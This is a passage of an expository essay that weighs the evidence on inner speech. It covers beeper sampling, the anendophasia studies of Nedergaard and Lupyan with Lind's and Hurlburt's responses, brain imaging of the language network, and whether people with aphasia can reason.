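Schwitzgebel thinks that people are often wrong about their own experience, even while they are having it, and he is not convinced that careful interviewing corrects this. Hurlburt agrees that people are often wrong. He says that many people, including experts, believe they talk to themselves constantly, then find from their own samples that they rarely or never do. In 2007 the two published a detailed joint examination of DES, which Hurlburt had invited partly so that a sceptic could scrutinise the method. They agreed that no known method of introspection disturbs experience less, though DES could still be inaccurate.

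If Schwitzgebel is right, his own figure of 59 per cent does not measure inner speech either. Hurlburt points out that Schwitzgebel and Moore open their paper by inviting readers to notice their experience, but are careful to claim in the results only that 59 per cent of people *reported* inner speech. Hurlburt finds this shift from experience to reports unhelpful, but it leaves open the possibility that nobody yet knows how often people inwardly speak the words they read.

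In a 2014 response to Hurlburt and his colleagues, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough argued that interviews may affect what people report, and that researchers need other methods alongside DES. Hurlburt and Heavey answered that a method must meet four conditions before its results can count as descriptions of experience. It must ask about definite moments, limit reports to what people directly experienced, set aside everyone's assumptions, and train participants over time. They say that questionnaires and ordinary experience sampling meet none of these conditions.

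That reply doesn't address the worry about interviews, because a method could be the only one designed to meet the four conditions and still push people towards certain answers. The request for exact words seems the most likely to do this. Someone who was saying "five past is too late" can repeat it, but someone whose inner speech was clipped and almost soundless may not be able to. After being asked several times for words they can't supply, they might conclude that there weren't any. Hurlburt and colleagues accept that a participant who can't give the words might have been speaking and forgotten them, though they think it somewhat more likely that she was not speaking. They also insist that the interviewer shouldn't decide from one such exchange, and should only help her notice more next time.

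Hurlburt also says inner speech is among the easiest experiences to recognise and describe, so trained participants are unlikely to miss much of it. This argument is convincing for Ellen's yell but less so for a fragment of a word.

Hurlburt acknowledges that Brouwers and colleagues may have undercounted inner speech despite their precautions, and that no data can show that they didn't. He would like people unconnected with him to repeat the work. They could randomly assign participants to interviewers who expect a lot of inner speech or to interviewers who expect little, then compare the figures.

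The 2016 study was a small step in that direction. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough were among the interviewers, and inner speaking occurred in 29 per cent of the samples from the scanner, close to the earlier average. But Hurlburt took part in every interview, there were only five participants, and lying in a scanner is not an everyday situation.

### Inner speech on demand and inner speech that just happens

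Researchers who scan people's brains to study inner speech usually tell them to produce some. The 2016 study mainly examined whether this resembles, in the brain, the inner speech that people have unprompted. Hurlburt and colleagues recruited seven native English speakers in Berlin, and five finished.

These five first lay in the scanner while prompts on a screen told them to imagine saying, seeing, hearing, feeling or sensing things, such as saying "elephant". They had seven seconds for each prompt. Over the next week or so, they learned DES in their everyday surroundings. They then returned to the scanner for nine 25-minute sessions with no task. Each session had four beeps, which produced 36 samples per person and 180 in total. The interviewers did not know what the scans showed.

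The researchers looked at the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps to produce speech, and Heschl's gyrus, which is part of the brain's first stage for processing sound. For the one left-handed participant, they used the right inferior frontal gyrus instead. When people said words on demand, activity went up in the frontal area and down in Heschl's gyrus. When the beep sounded during spontaneous inner speech, activity went up in Heschl's gyrus and did not change significantly in the frontal area.

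None of these findings is secure, because the study had only five participants. Each had inner speaking in at least five of their 36 samples, but for anyone near that minimum the result depends on only a few moments. The lack of a significant change in so small a group is weak evidence that nothing changed. The comparison was also uneven, since the prompted speech came in blocks of 32 seconds and each unprompted sample was an instant. The researchers report a correlation of 0.73 between how often people had inner speaking in the scanner and how often they had it outside, but with five people a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in six.

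Still, the result for Heschl's gyrus is some evidence against the sceptics. If participants had made up their inner speech in the interviews, or the interviewers had talked them into it, there would be no obvious reason for activity in a part of the brain that deals with sound to differ at those moments. A larger study could check this properly, and could also test whether people sometimes miss their inner speech, by looking for the same pattern at moments when they denied having any.

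The study also bears on the Mount Royal page's proposal to look for activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus in people who say they have no inner voice. That area is a reasonable place to look when a screen prompts someone to repeat "elephant". But if the 2016 result holds up, activity there during the task is a poor guide to whether they talk to themselves the rest of the time. Someone who never does so spontaneously might still be able to repeat the word when asked, and the scan would then show activity from a kind of speech they don't use in their ordinary thinking.

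## Whether some people have no inner speech, and how they perform

Beeper samples can show that someone rarely talks to themselves silently, but showing that they never do would take months of sampling. Nedergaard and Lupyan instead used a questionnaire to find people who report little inner speech and people who report a lot, then gave both groups tasks that inner speech should make easier. If the questionnaire answers had nothing to do with what goes on in people's heads, the groups should have performed alike.

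Nedergaard and Lupyan chose the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech after consulting people who say they have none. Researchers already used "anauralia" for a lack of imagined sound, but they thought that word didn't fit. Inner speech can involve the feel of speaking as well as the sound, and many people who say they have no inner voice can still play music in their heads.

### Who counted as having little inner speech

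People completing the verbal scale of the Internal Representations Questionnaire (IRQ) rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about thinking in words, such as that they think through problems in conversation with themselves. Nedergaard and Lupyan invited people who had scored 3.5 or lower, or 4.25 or higher, from a pool of 1,037 undergraduates and online crowd workers who had already completed it for unrelated studies. After they excluded ten people who answered at random, missed a task or ignored the instructions, there were 46 participants with less inner speech, from the lowest fifth of the pool, and 47 with more, from roughly the top 29 per cent.

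A cut-off of 3.5 for low inner speech is surprisingly high. Someone with that score agrees with the statements slightly more than they disagree, and counts as low only because most people agree so strongly. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their low group reported some inner speech.

It is unclear how many of the 46 people in the low group had no inner voice. BrainFacts' *Scientists Explore Why Some People Can’t Imagine Sounds* gives an estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of people have none. If all of those people would score in the lowest fifth on the scale, they made up a quarter to a half of the low group. If the true figure is nearer 1 per cent, the group probably contained about two such people.

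A low score may also reflect the style of someone's inner speech more than the amount. Scores on the verbal scale correlated at 0.70 with a measure of how much people's inner speech takes the form of dialogue, and the low group said they rehearsed future conversations and revised past ones much less often. For example, Christine, who silently told herself that her little toe was ugly, could make such remarks all day and still disagree that she has conversations with herself.

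The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about *d* = 0.6, where *d* is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. With a difference that large, the average person in the better group outperforms about 73 per cent of the other group. The study would have missed a difference half that size about 70 per cent of the time, so the groups may still differ modestly where it found no difference. Nedergaard and Lupyan shared their data and code but did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their planned analyses before collecting the data.

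### Remembering words and judging rhymes

In the memory task, participants saw five written words one after another and then typed them in order. They did this 24 times, eight with each of three sets of words. One set has words that sound alike, such as "bought", "caught" and "sort". Another has words that look alike but sound different, such as "rough" and "dough". The control set has words with little in common, such as "plea" and "friend". People often remember a short list by silently repeating it, so those who do this less should recall fewer words.

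In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures and had five seconds to decide whether their names rhymed. Of the 60 pairs, 20 had rhyming names with similar spellings (sock and clock), 20 had rhyming names with different spellings (drawer and door), and 20 did not rhyme. Because the screen showed only pictures, participants had to think of both names and compare the sounds.

| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
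|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, out of 5: control words | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct rhyme judgments: similar spellings | 92% | 84% |
| Different spellings | 84% | 78% |
| Pairs that do not rhyme | 98% | 96% |

Higher verbal scores predicted better recall across the three sets of words (*p* = 0.011) and more accurate rhyme judgments across the three kinds of pair (*p* = 0.005). The rhyme result is more secure because the memory result narrowly misses the threshold set by a common correction for multiple tests. Nedergaard and Lupyan tested about six main outcomes in the whole study, counting speed and accuracy separately, and the correction for six tests requires *p* to be below about 0.008.

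Four people in the low group and none in the high group were non-native speakers of English, which might have affected scores on both tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because those four would have had to get nearly all the similarly spelled rhymes wrong to account for the gap there, and even scores of zero would not account for the gap on the control words.

Nedergaard and Lupyan had also predicted that the low group might be less confused by words that sound alike. People tend to hold a list in memory by its sounds, and they mix up similar sounds. But the groups did not really differ. When the words sounded alike, the high group recalled 0.76 fewer words than with the control words, and the low group recalled 0.67 fewer. On average, the low group seems to have stored printed words by their sound much as the high group did.

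Nautilus' *People Who Can't Picture Sound in Their Minds* (2024) describes an even smaller study, unpublished at the time, with a similar result. Anthony Lambert and Zoé Mi Schelp, of the University of Auckland, gave lists of similar-sounding words, such as "cab, can, cad, cap", to ten people who can't imagine sounds and ten who can. The similarity caused both groups about the same trouble. Schelp suggests that people who can't imagine sounds may still have an inner voice, and Lambert suggests that their brains may represent the sounds unconsciously. Either explanation could apply to Nedergaard and Lupyan's low group, but most of that group could also have had ordinary inner speech and used it less.

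In the study, people with less inner speech took about a tenth of a second longer on average to judge whether words rhymed, for each kind of pair. But people's speeds vary so much that this could easily be chance, and verbal scores did not predict the speed of correct answers (*p* = 0.42). Many accounts of the study, including BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice* and Lind's commentary, still say that people with less inner speech were slower. The published confidence intervals may have misled some readers, because the two groups' intervals don't overlap for similarly spelled rhymes. These intervals appear to leave out how much people differ from one another, which makes them unsuitable for comparing groups.

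### Switching tasks and telling animals apart

The third task was a version of the arithmetic task that Emerson and Miyake used to study self-reminders. Participants added 3 to each of 30 numbers, subtracted 3 from each of 30 others, and then alternated between adding and subtracting 3 on three more lists. Colours showed the next operation on one list, and plus or minus signs showed it on another. The third list had no cues, so participants had to remember which operation they had just done. In earlier experiments, people who had to keep repeating a word were particularly bad at alternating without cues, so one might expect people with little inner speech to struggle with the third list too.

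On the list without cues, alternating added about 0.27 seconds per problem in both groups. The low group got 93 per cent of these problems right and the high group 95 per cent, and verbal scores predicted neither speed nor accuracy.

Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped with the index finger for one kind of problem and the middle finger for the other. The tool view predicts such strategies. But a reminder needs only one word, and people with a little inner speech could have supplied it, so the result is weaker evidence about people with none.

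In the last task, Nedergaard and Lupyan asked participants whether two black silhouettes, drawn from a set of three cats and three dogs, were exactly the same picture. Participants took about 0.08 seconds longer to tell two dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat. On Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, the silent label "dog" could make two dogs look more alike, so people with more inner speech should show a larger delay. The delay was the same whatever their inner-speech scores. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest either that language doesn't cause this delay or that the task is too fast for inner speech to play much part.

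Nedergaard and Lupyan also examined how scores on different tasks were correlated. In the low group, people who recalled more words tended to be better at the harder rhymes, with a correlation of 0.48, and at switching without cues. The correlations in the high group were weaker, between 0.16 and 0.30. They infer that people with less inner speech rely more on a single mechanism for all three tasks. This seems premature, because with groups of this size, even the gap between 0.48 and 0.16 would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

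### When people talked aloud

After the memory task, 13 people in the low group and 10 in the high group said they had talked aloud to help themselves remember. About half of each group said they had named the pictures aloud in the rhyme task. On both tasks, people with lower verbal scores did worse than those with higher scores among participants who kept quiet, but not among those who talked aloud.

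Nedergaard and Lupyan conclude that using speech helped, whether silently or aloud. If so, the low group could name things and hear rhymes but lacked the habit of doing so silently. It also means that the group's questionnaire answers reflected a real difference, because talking aloud should do little for people who were already talking to themselves silently without noticing.

However, the participants chose whether to talk. Anyone willing to name 120 pictures aloud is probably trying hard, and Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that differences in conscientiousness could explain some of their results. They also urge caution about this kind of comparison, which splits already small groups. A better experiment would randomly assign half the participants to speak aloud and half to stay silent.

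### Why none of this is a test of reasoning

None of the four tasks required more than one step of reasoning. Judging that "sock" rhymes with "clock" takes a single comparison. Even on the arithmetic list without cues, participants only had to remember whether they had just added or subtracted, and never had to use one answer to get the next. By contrast, Ines and Tomas, the invented travellers, each had to work out when they would arrive, see that this was too late, and therefore move on to another train.

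The two tasks on which the low group did worse are about words themselves, so supporters of the verbal view and of the tool view would both have predicted the result. Neither this result nor the equal scores on the other tasks show whether people with less inner speech reason well or badly.

If the memory result holds up, the difference might still hurt problem solving indirectly. Someone who holds half a word fewer in mind could lose track of an earlier result in a long problem, at least if they were storing it as a word and had no paper. A simple test would be to give both groups problems of increasing length, with and without a notepad.

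### Lind's objection and Hurlburt's reply

In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice*, Lind accepts the differences between the groups and calls them an original contribution. But he objects to the conclusion that some people have no inner speech at all, and finds no compelling evidence for it in the results, earlier studies or anecdotes.

He is surely right about the 2024 results. We would expect people who talk to themselves a little to do worse at rhymes than people who talk to themselves constantly, so the same averages could have come from 46 people who all had some inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan nearly concede this when they say that someone should screen a larger group for people who report no inner speech. The title of their paper, *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, claims more than the tasks could show.

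Lind and his opponents both cite descriptive experience sampling (DES), Hurlburt's beeper method, in their support. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt responded that they were confusing validity with fidelity. A measure is valid, in his sense, if its scores predict the other things they should, and it has fidelity if it describes the experience as it occurred.

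Scores on the verbal scale of the IRQ predict how well people judge rhymes, so the scale has some validity, but this could be true even if everyone had overstated their inner speech. That kind of validity may be enough for what psychologists call a construct, a trait such as conscientiousness that nobody experiences directly and that psychologists infer from a pattern of answers and behaviour. Hurlburt objects that Nedergaard and Lupyan studied anendophasia as though it were a construct and then drew conclusions about what people experience. Rhyme tests cannot establish that a person has no inner speech.

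So far this supports Lind, but Hurlburt thinks that people with anendophasia do exist, probably in large numbers. He says that sampling about 500 people has convinced him that many of them never or almost never speak inwardly. Mount Royal University says that people who report no inner speech at all when beeped are very rare. The two may not disagree much about the facts, because Hurlburt distinguishes people who are completely anendophasic from people who are mostly so, and grants that it may be impossible in practice to tell them apart. Even someone who reported no inner speech in 48 samples could still speak inwardly for almost an hour a day.

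How much weight Hurlburt's impression deserves depends on how many samples each of those people gave, and on whether his interviews make people less likely to report faint or clipped words. It is still better evidence about experience than a questionnaire score. Lind's position holds on the narrow question, since nobody has shown that any particular person has no inner speech at all. But that is a poor reason to believe that everyone has an inner voice in the ordinary sense, because a person who silently says only a word or two a week would fit Lind's position and could still correctly say that they have no inner voice.

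The word "anendophasia" has started to cover people with almost no inner speech as well as those with none. Cleveland Clinic's *Anendophasia*, a page for patients last updated in March 2026, defines the term as the absence "or near-absence" of an inner voice.

### The search for an objective test

Nobody seems to have repeated the four tasks with a new sample, and Nedergaard and Lupyan do not appear to have published a reply to Lind. The closest thing to a follow-up is research in Grenoble on people who report that their inner language has no sound. LPNC, the psychology laboratory there, says that 2 to 6 per cent of people report inner language without any sensation, whether of sound, speaking or written words.

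In *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues gave 53 people a rhyme task. Ten reported no imagined speech sounds, 14 reported weak ones and 29 were typical. Everyone did the task once under articulatory suppression, which occupies the speech system, and once while tapping a foot. Suppression slowed all three groups but reduced accuracy significantly more in the typical group than in the other two.

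This result counts against the idea that people who report a silent mind have ordinary inner speech and fail to notice it. If they did, keeping their speech system busy should have reduced their accuracy as much as anyone's. But the drop may also have been smaller because these people were worse at rhymes to begin with, as Nedergaard and Lupyan's low group was, and so had less accuracy to lose. The result is preliminary because the key group had only ten people, and Pesci and colleagues are running a larger version of the study.

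In their view, these people may still have inner speech, which is speech production that stops before it reaches the mouth. The person hears a voice if production stops late, but hears nothing if it stops early, when the brain has only worked out which sounds make up the word. Someone who hears nothing might tell one researcher that they have no inner voice and another that they think in words, which may be partly why the estimates vary so much. *Anauralia and aphantasia* (Lambert, Schelp and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.8 per cent of a large representative sample couldn't imagine sounds, according to a summary by the Aphantasia Network. If 5 to 10 per cent of people really have no inner voice, most of them can still imagine other sounds.

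Performance tests have given mixed results. Pounder, Eardley and colleagues (2024) gave tasks meant to require imagined sound to people who say they can't imagine sounds and to people who can, and found no clear difference in performance (*No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*). Those who say they can't imagine sounds might do well on such tasks because they can after all, or because they can manage without doing so.

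Huson and colleagues used a listening test to try to measure the experience more directly. According to the Aphantasia Network's summary, silently repeating a syllable changed what typical people heard in an ambiguous sound, but had a smaller effect, on average, on people who report no inner voice. This effect is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer because participants would have to know which way the syllable should bias them. But the test can't yet show whether a particular person has an inner voice, and even a perfected version would measure only inner speech produced on request.

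### Whether the argument needs people with no inner speech at all

According to the argument from variation, people without inner speech reason consciously, so conscious reasoning can't be inner speech. The argument doesn't need people who have no inner speech at all, at least when it is used against the claim that all conscious reasoning is inner speech. If it did, Lind's objection would defeat it.

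Suppose that a tax adviser has inner speech in 2 per cent of her waking moments, or about 19 minutes a day, and spends four hours a day working through her clients' problems. Even if all 19 minutes fell within those four hours, more than nine-tenths of the work would involve no inner speech. Someone who thinks that all conscious reasoning is inner speech would have to say that for most of those four hours she was reasoning unconsciously, not reasoning, or talking to herself without noticing. They would have to say the same about a colleague with no inner speech at all, so using the colleague as the example would be tidier but would not rule out any of these replies.

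Some versions of the verbal view cover only mental acts that take a moment, and for these a complete absence of inner speech matters more than its rarity. In Frankish's version, a reasoner adopts a sentence as a premise and then sticks to it. Saying "Suppose they sell the house in April" silently takes perhaps two seconds, so in 19 minutes of inner speech the adviser could adopt several hundred premises, then spend the wordless hours working out what follows from them. Rare inner speech is therefore no evidence against Frankish's version.

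To refute it, a critic would need either a person who never has inner speech or a record of what the adviser was experiencing when she adopted the premise. If Hurlburt is right that sampling can't separate "never" from "almost never", getting the record is more realistic. Random beeps would hardly ever catch a two-second event, but an experimenter could set the problem, introduce the assumption about April halfway through, and sound the beeper just as she adopts it.

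## Whether people who feel no inner speech still reason in language

The tax adviser who spends most of her working day without inner speech might still be reasoning in language. Her brain could form the sentence "if they sell in April, they pay more" and act on it without her hearing it in her mind. A defender of the verbal view who makes this argument can accept every report of wordless experience, including that of Tomas, the invented traveller with no inner voice, without claiming that he has an inner voice and hasn't noticed it.

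Saying that people who feel no inner speech still reason in language changes the claim from one about an experience to one about a process. The new claim is that when people reason, their brains put words together in the grammar of a natural language, whether or not they feel it happening. Introspection can't settle that, but brain scans and studies of people who have lost language might.

### Speech that stops before it has a sound

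Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, lists the usual stages of speaking as forming a message, choosing the words, encoding their sounds and articulating them. In ordinary inner speech, people hold back only the articulation. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*, propose that in unsymbolized (wordless) thinking people start the same process but stop earlier, before the brain issues any motor command.

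Gregory (2018) explains the mechanism in a commentary also titled *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking*. On this account, the brain prepares a command to speak and cancels it, but still predicts what the person would have heard, and that prediction is the inner voice. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique add an earlier step, in which the person intends to express a particular meaning and the brain predicts that meaning. If the process stops there, the person knows what they were going to say but hears nothing.

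This fits several features of the reports. When Abigail wonders whether Julio will drive his car or his truck, her thought has a subject and a predicate, like a sentence. People can usually put such thoughts into words easily, choosing among a few similar wordings. They also feel that they are doing the thinking, just as they feel that they are doing the talking when they speak. Unsymbolized thoughts typically arrive all at once, which seems unlike a sentence. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique reply that a sentence unfolds in time only when someone tries to pronounce it.

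None of this shows that the thoughts are in English or Spanish. They could be in Mentalese, the brain's supposed private code. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique argue against this by noting that Dorothy preferred "it sounds like an old lady" to "I sound like an old lady" as the wording of her thought. They argue that she could tell these apart only if the thought had an explicit grammatical subject or a verb that agreed with one, as sentences of her language do. But one thought is about a noise and the other is about Dorothy, so any code that can represent noises and people could distinguish them. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that Mentalese might mark the difference in its own way, and say only that it would be strange for people to recognise it so easily.

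It is also unclear how much language remains in speech that stops this early. If Abigail stops before choosing any words, she has a message that she could have put into words, which is also what she has on the wordless view. If her thought already has English grammar, it is linguistic in a substantial sense, but the fact that she can describe it easily is weak evidence that it has that grammar. Jorba describes an unsymbolized thought as fully determined but non-linguistic. On her account, putting it into words lets the thinker know it in a new way, much as naming an emotion can. She allows that in other cases the inner sentence is the thought itself.

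### Thoughts in fragments

A defender could instead say that Tomas had condensed inner speech, perhaps just a faint "late", and missed it.

But a fragment leaves out most of the thought. *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought* discusses someone to whom the words "Meeting tomorrow!" suddenly occur. They know which meeting it is and which day "tomorrow" refers to, though the words specify neither. The words would also be the same whether they were remembering the meeting or deciding to hold one. Similarly, "late" doesn't specify which train is late, or for what. If Tomas knew all that, most of his thought was not in the word. Condensed inner speech may well be common, but the more condensed it is, the less plausible it is that the thinking consists of the words.

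The same paper objects to the idea that the brain constantly produces sentences, most of which go unnoticed. This would take a lot of processing for little benefit, and it is simpler to suppose that people produce inner speech in order to attend to their thoughts. The objection is reasonable if the sentences have no use until someone notices them. It doesn't work against the view that the sentences do the reasoning, since they would then be useful even if unnoticed.

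### Jackendoff's unconscious thoughts

In *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech*, Jackendoff and Lobina (2020) disagree about what inner speech contributes to reasoning. Jackendoff, a linguist, thinks that people are conscious of the sound of inner speech while its meaning stays unconscious. This is nearly the opposite of Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's view that people can be conscious of a meaning without its sound.

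In his account, a sentence links three structures: its sounds, its grammar and its meaning. A good translation preserves the meaning, which he calls conceptual structure, so the meaning belongs to no particular language. Reasoning takes place in conceptual structure. People experience only the sound and a feeling that it means something, and a string of speech sounds, he says, is "made of the wrong units for supporting reasoning".

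Jackendoff concludes from two examples that an experience of language gets its form from sound. People can silently recite the meaningless phrase "otkin adarab utal" and experience it much like language. Conversely, someone with a word on the tip of their tongue has the meaning but not the sound, and finds a blank where the word should be.

The second example supports Jackendoff less than he suggests. The person searching for the word can reject "salacious" as soon as somebody offers it, so they must be able to use the meaning to make a decision, and they can report that the suggestion is wrong. By the standard of access, the meaning seems to be conscious already. Abigail's thought is an even bigger problem for him, because she reported a definite question rather than a blank.

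Jackendoff nevertheless thinks that inner speech has an important role. He describes its sound as a "handle" that people can attend to, which lets them recall a thought, compare it with others or treat it as a supposition. He thinks that people need conscious language to learn the number system, the rules of games and much of science. Lobina doubts that inner speech has such a role in slow, deliberate reasoning. Even if Jackendoff is right, his account is closer to the tool view than to the verbal view, because he distinguishes the handle from the thought.

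### Whether the escape saves the claim

Jackendoff abandons the claim that conscious reasoning is verbal, since on his account the reasoning is neither conscious nor verbal. Carruthers proposed in 2002 that the reasoning takes place in soundless sentences, which are linguistic but unconscious. Only on Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's account is the reasoning both conscious and, if they are right about grammar, linguistic.

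Whether this counts as inner speech depends on the definition. *The activity view of inner speech* (Martínez-Manrique and Vicente, 2015) distinguishes the thesis that conscious thought requires inner speech from the thesis that inner speech is defined by its format. Unsymbolized thoughts are not inner speech if that format is silent sound, but they might be if inner speech is the activity of speaking, even when the speaker stops early. A defender who adopts the second definition can still say that all conscious reasoning is inner speech, but the claim no longer implies that Ines, the traveller who talks to herself, experiences anything that Tomas doesn't. The claim would then be interesting only if people's brains really do construct language when they reason.

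### What the language network does during reasoning

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people who feel no inner speech do not reason in language. Much of their evidence comes from scans of what they call the language network, a set of connected brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere. Researchers find these areas in each person by comparing brain activity during language with activity during a control task that looks or sounds similar. The areas respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to words than to nonsense words. They respond to spoken, written and signed language, and they are active when people produce sentences as well as when they understand them.

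This makes the language network a good place to look for inner sentences that people aren't aware of. A sentence without sound might not activate the nearby areas that plan speech movements and process speech sounds, but if it has words and grammar, it should activate the language network.

According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network responds little when people do arithmetic, reason in formal logic, hold information in working memory, control their responses, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Arithmetic, logic and hard new problems mostly engage a different set of areas, the multiple demand network. For planning, Fedorenko and colleagues cite evidence from patients.

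The experiments on repeating "the" suggest that silent words help with arithmetic, even though the language network does little during it. Both findings can be true if the words only help people remember where they are in a problem. Someone who silently repeats "forty-two" while working out the next step may be using speech sounds to remember the number and doing the calculation without sentences.

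The scans are strong evidence against the idea that all reasoning depends on unfelt sentences. They are weaker evidence against the use of a brief phrase, because a scanner might not pick up two silent words in the middle of a long problem. The tasks also differ from choosing a train or advising a client. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that someone may yet find a kind of thinking that engages the language network, though they say nobody has. These averages also don't show what happens in someone like Tomas. Researchers could scan people as they solve everyday problems and see whether the language network responds more in those who report no inner speech than in those who report a lot.

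### Imaging that points the other way

*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* reports that people whose first language is a sign language had more activity in both hemispheres, including the left-hemisphere language areas, during a reasoning task than during a fill-in task. How far this supports the process claim depends on whether the fill-in task involved as much language as the reasoning task, and on whether the activity was in each person's own language network, because areas that respond to difficult problems lie very close to it.

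Other work suggests that different kinds of reasoning depend on different brain areas. The title of *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* links both kinds to the right side of the brain, whereas most people's language network is on the left. The paper also discusses a proposal by Prado and colleagues that the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains some of the language areas, supports arguments such as "All As are Bs, all Bs are Cs, so all As are Cs", while areas on the right support arguments about whether one thing is to the left of another. This proposal would fit the claim that only some reasoning is verbal, but the left inferior frontal gyrus has several functions, so activity there does not show that anyone was building sentences.

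### Whether the purpose of language matters

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features you would expect of a communication system. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together in a sentence tend to be close together. Many words are ambiguous, which saves effort when a listener can work out the meaning from context. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous, so ambiguity is harder to explain if language is mainly for thinking.

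This is weak evidence about whether people reason in language now. Something that developed for communication could have acquired a second use, as it did for the hominids Dennett imagined, who started answering their own questions. Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that some people have good language but poor reasoning, for instance after brain damage. This shows that language is not enough for reasoning, which is consistent with the verbal view.

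In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies that language has no purpose, though it creates thoughts, which people communicate primarily to themselves. His argument, drawn from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, doesn't explain how people could reason after losing language. The philosopher Guy Dove objected more modestly, telling The New York Times (2024) that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it. His position fits the view that language is a tool, since he accepts that thoughts don't need language but thinks language can improve them.

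### What people can do without grammar

If people reason by building sentences, those who can no longer build or understand them should have great difficulty reasoning. Researchers can test this by studying people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. Fedorenko and colleagues report that some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, plan, draw logical inferences and reason about causes. Rosemary Varley's patient, for example, drove and managed the family finances.

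In 2006, Apperly and colleagues described another patient, who had severely impaired grammar but passed two kinds of false-belief test. In the simpler kind, one has to realise, for example, that Anna will look for her keys in the drawer because she doesn't know someone has moved them. In the harder kind, one has to work out what Ben thinks Anna believes. Stating the answer requires a clause inside a clause inside a sentence, so it is hard to see how someone with such poor grammar could have reached it by silently constructing that sentence.

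Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) point out in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* that the same patient did very badly on tests of planning and self-control. They also describe a study in which Bek, Varley and colleagues gave five people with aphasia a task like the coloured-wall experiment that Carruthers relied on. Bek and colleagues concluded that language was not critical for the task but probably helped.

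### The evidence that aphasia harms reasoning

Baldo and colleagues think that these case studies give too favourable a picture. They analysed the records of people who had had a single stroke in the left hemisphere and had taken tests that require no spoken answer. One group of 60, including 37 with aphasia, took two picture tests and a face-matching test. A group of 81, including 46 with aphasia, took a card-sorting test, in which people have to work out an unstated rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect", then notice when the rule changes.

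| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Pointing to what is missing from a picture | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |
| Card-sorting categories completed, out of 6 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

After adjusting for factors such as age, education and the size of the damaged area, Baldo and colleagues found significant differences in story ordering and card sorting, but not in finding missing parts or matching faces. They conclude that language supports reasoning in particular, since the missing-part test requires less reasoning. People who understood language better also tended to complete more card-sorting categories (a correlation of 0.46).

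The comparison between the picture tests is less convincing than this suggests. The gap was 26 points for story order and 19.5 for missing parts, and Baldo and colleagues report no test of whether those gaps differed. Judged against norms for healthy people of the same age, seven people with aphasia (18.9 per cent) were significantly impaired at finding missing parts, which involves less reasoning, but only five (13.5 per cent) at story order.

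In the group of 60, the average damaged area was also more than four times as large in people with aphasia. Adjusting for a difference that big relies on assumptions about how each extra bit of damage affects the scores. The location of the damage matters too, because a stroke in the language areas can easily reach neighbouring areas that people need for reasoning. Baldo and colleagues accept that separate but overlapping networks might explain their results.

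*Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a similar problem with arithmetic. It linked difficulty with exact numbers to damage in left-hemisphere language regions, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the severity of people's aphasia. We would expect this result if exact arithmetic depends partly on language, or if strokes that badly damage language tend to damage number skills too.

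The card-sorting results are harder to dismiss, because all seven people with the most severe comprehension problems completed at most one category. They had Wernicke's aphasia or a related type, which impairs both understanding language and producing meaningful language. Baldo and colleagues think that earlier studies mostly tested people who had lost grammar but could still match words to pictures, and who may have kept some inner speech. In one study they cite, 82 per cent of patients who mainly had trouble producing speech said they could hear in their head the word they wanted.

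Still, one person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent at putting pictures in order. Baldo and colleagues call this score moderately impaired, but it is above the average for stroke patients without aphasia. They claim only that language helps reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it.

Baldo and colleagues also agree with the researchers they criticise that people can reason without grammar. Many of their patients with very poor grammar did well at card sorting and story ordering. This is a problem for the unfelt-speech reply, because Carruthers's soundless sentences and Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's unspoken ones both need grammar. A defender could reply that these patients had lost only the ability to use grammar in communication and still had it for thinking, but it is hard to see what evidence there could be for this grammar if it shows in neither their speech nor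 their understanding.

### A woman who learned language at 32

To avoid the complications of brain damage, Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman they call Chelsea. She was born with severe to profound hearing loss and had no exposure to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar.

Chelsea was average or better at finding missing parts of pictures, copying patterns with blocks and doing jigsaws, but consistently impaired at putting pictures in order. On a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, she solved every item that required only visual matching, but 20 per cent of those that required working out how the parts were related. Her parents had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, yet they scored normally on these tests, so a short education probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But Chelsea had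 no schooling before 32, and without language she had also missed most of what people learn from one another.

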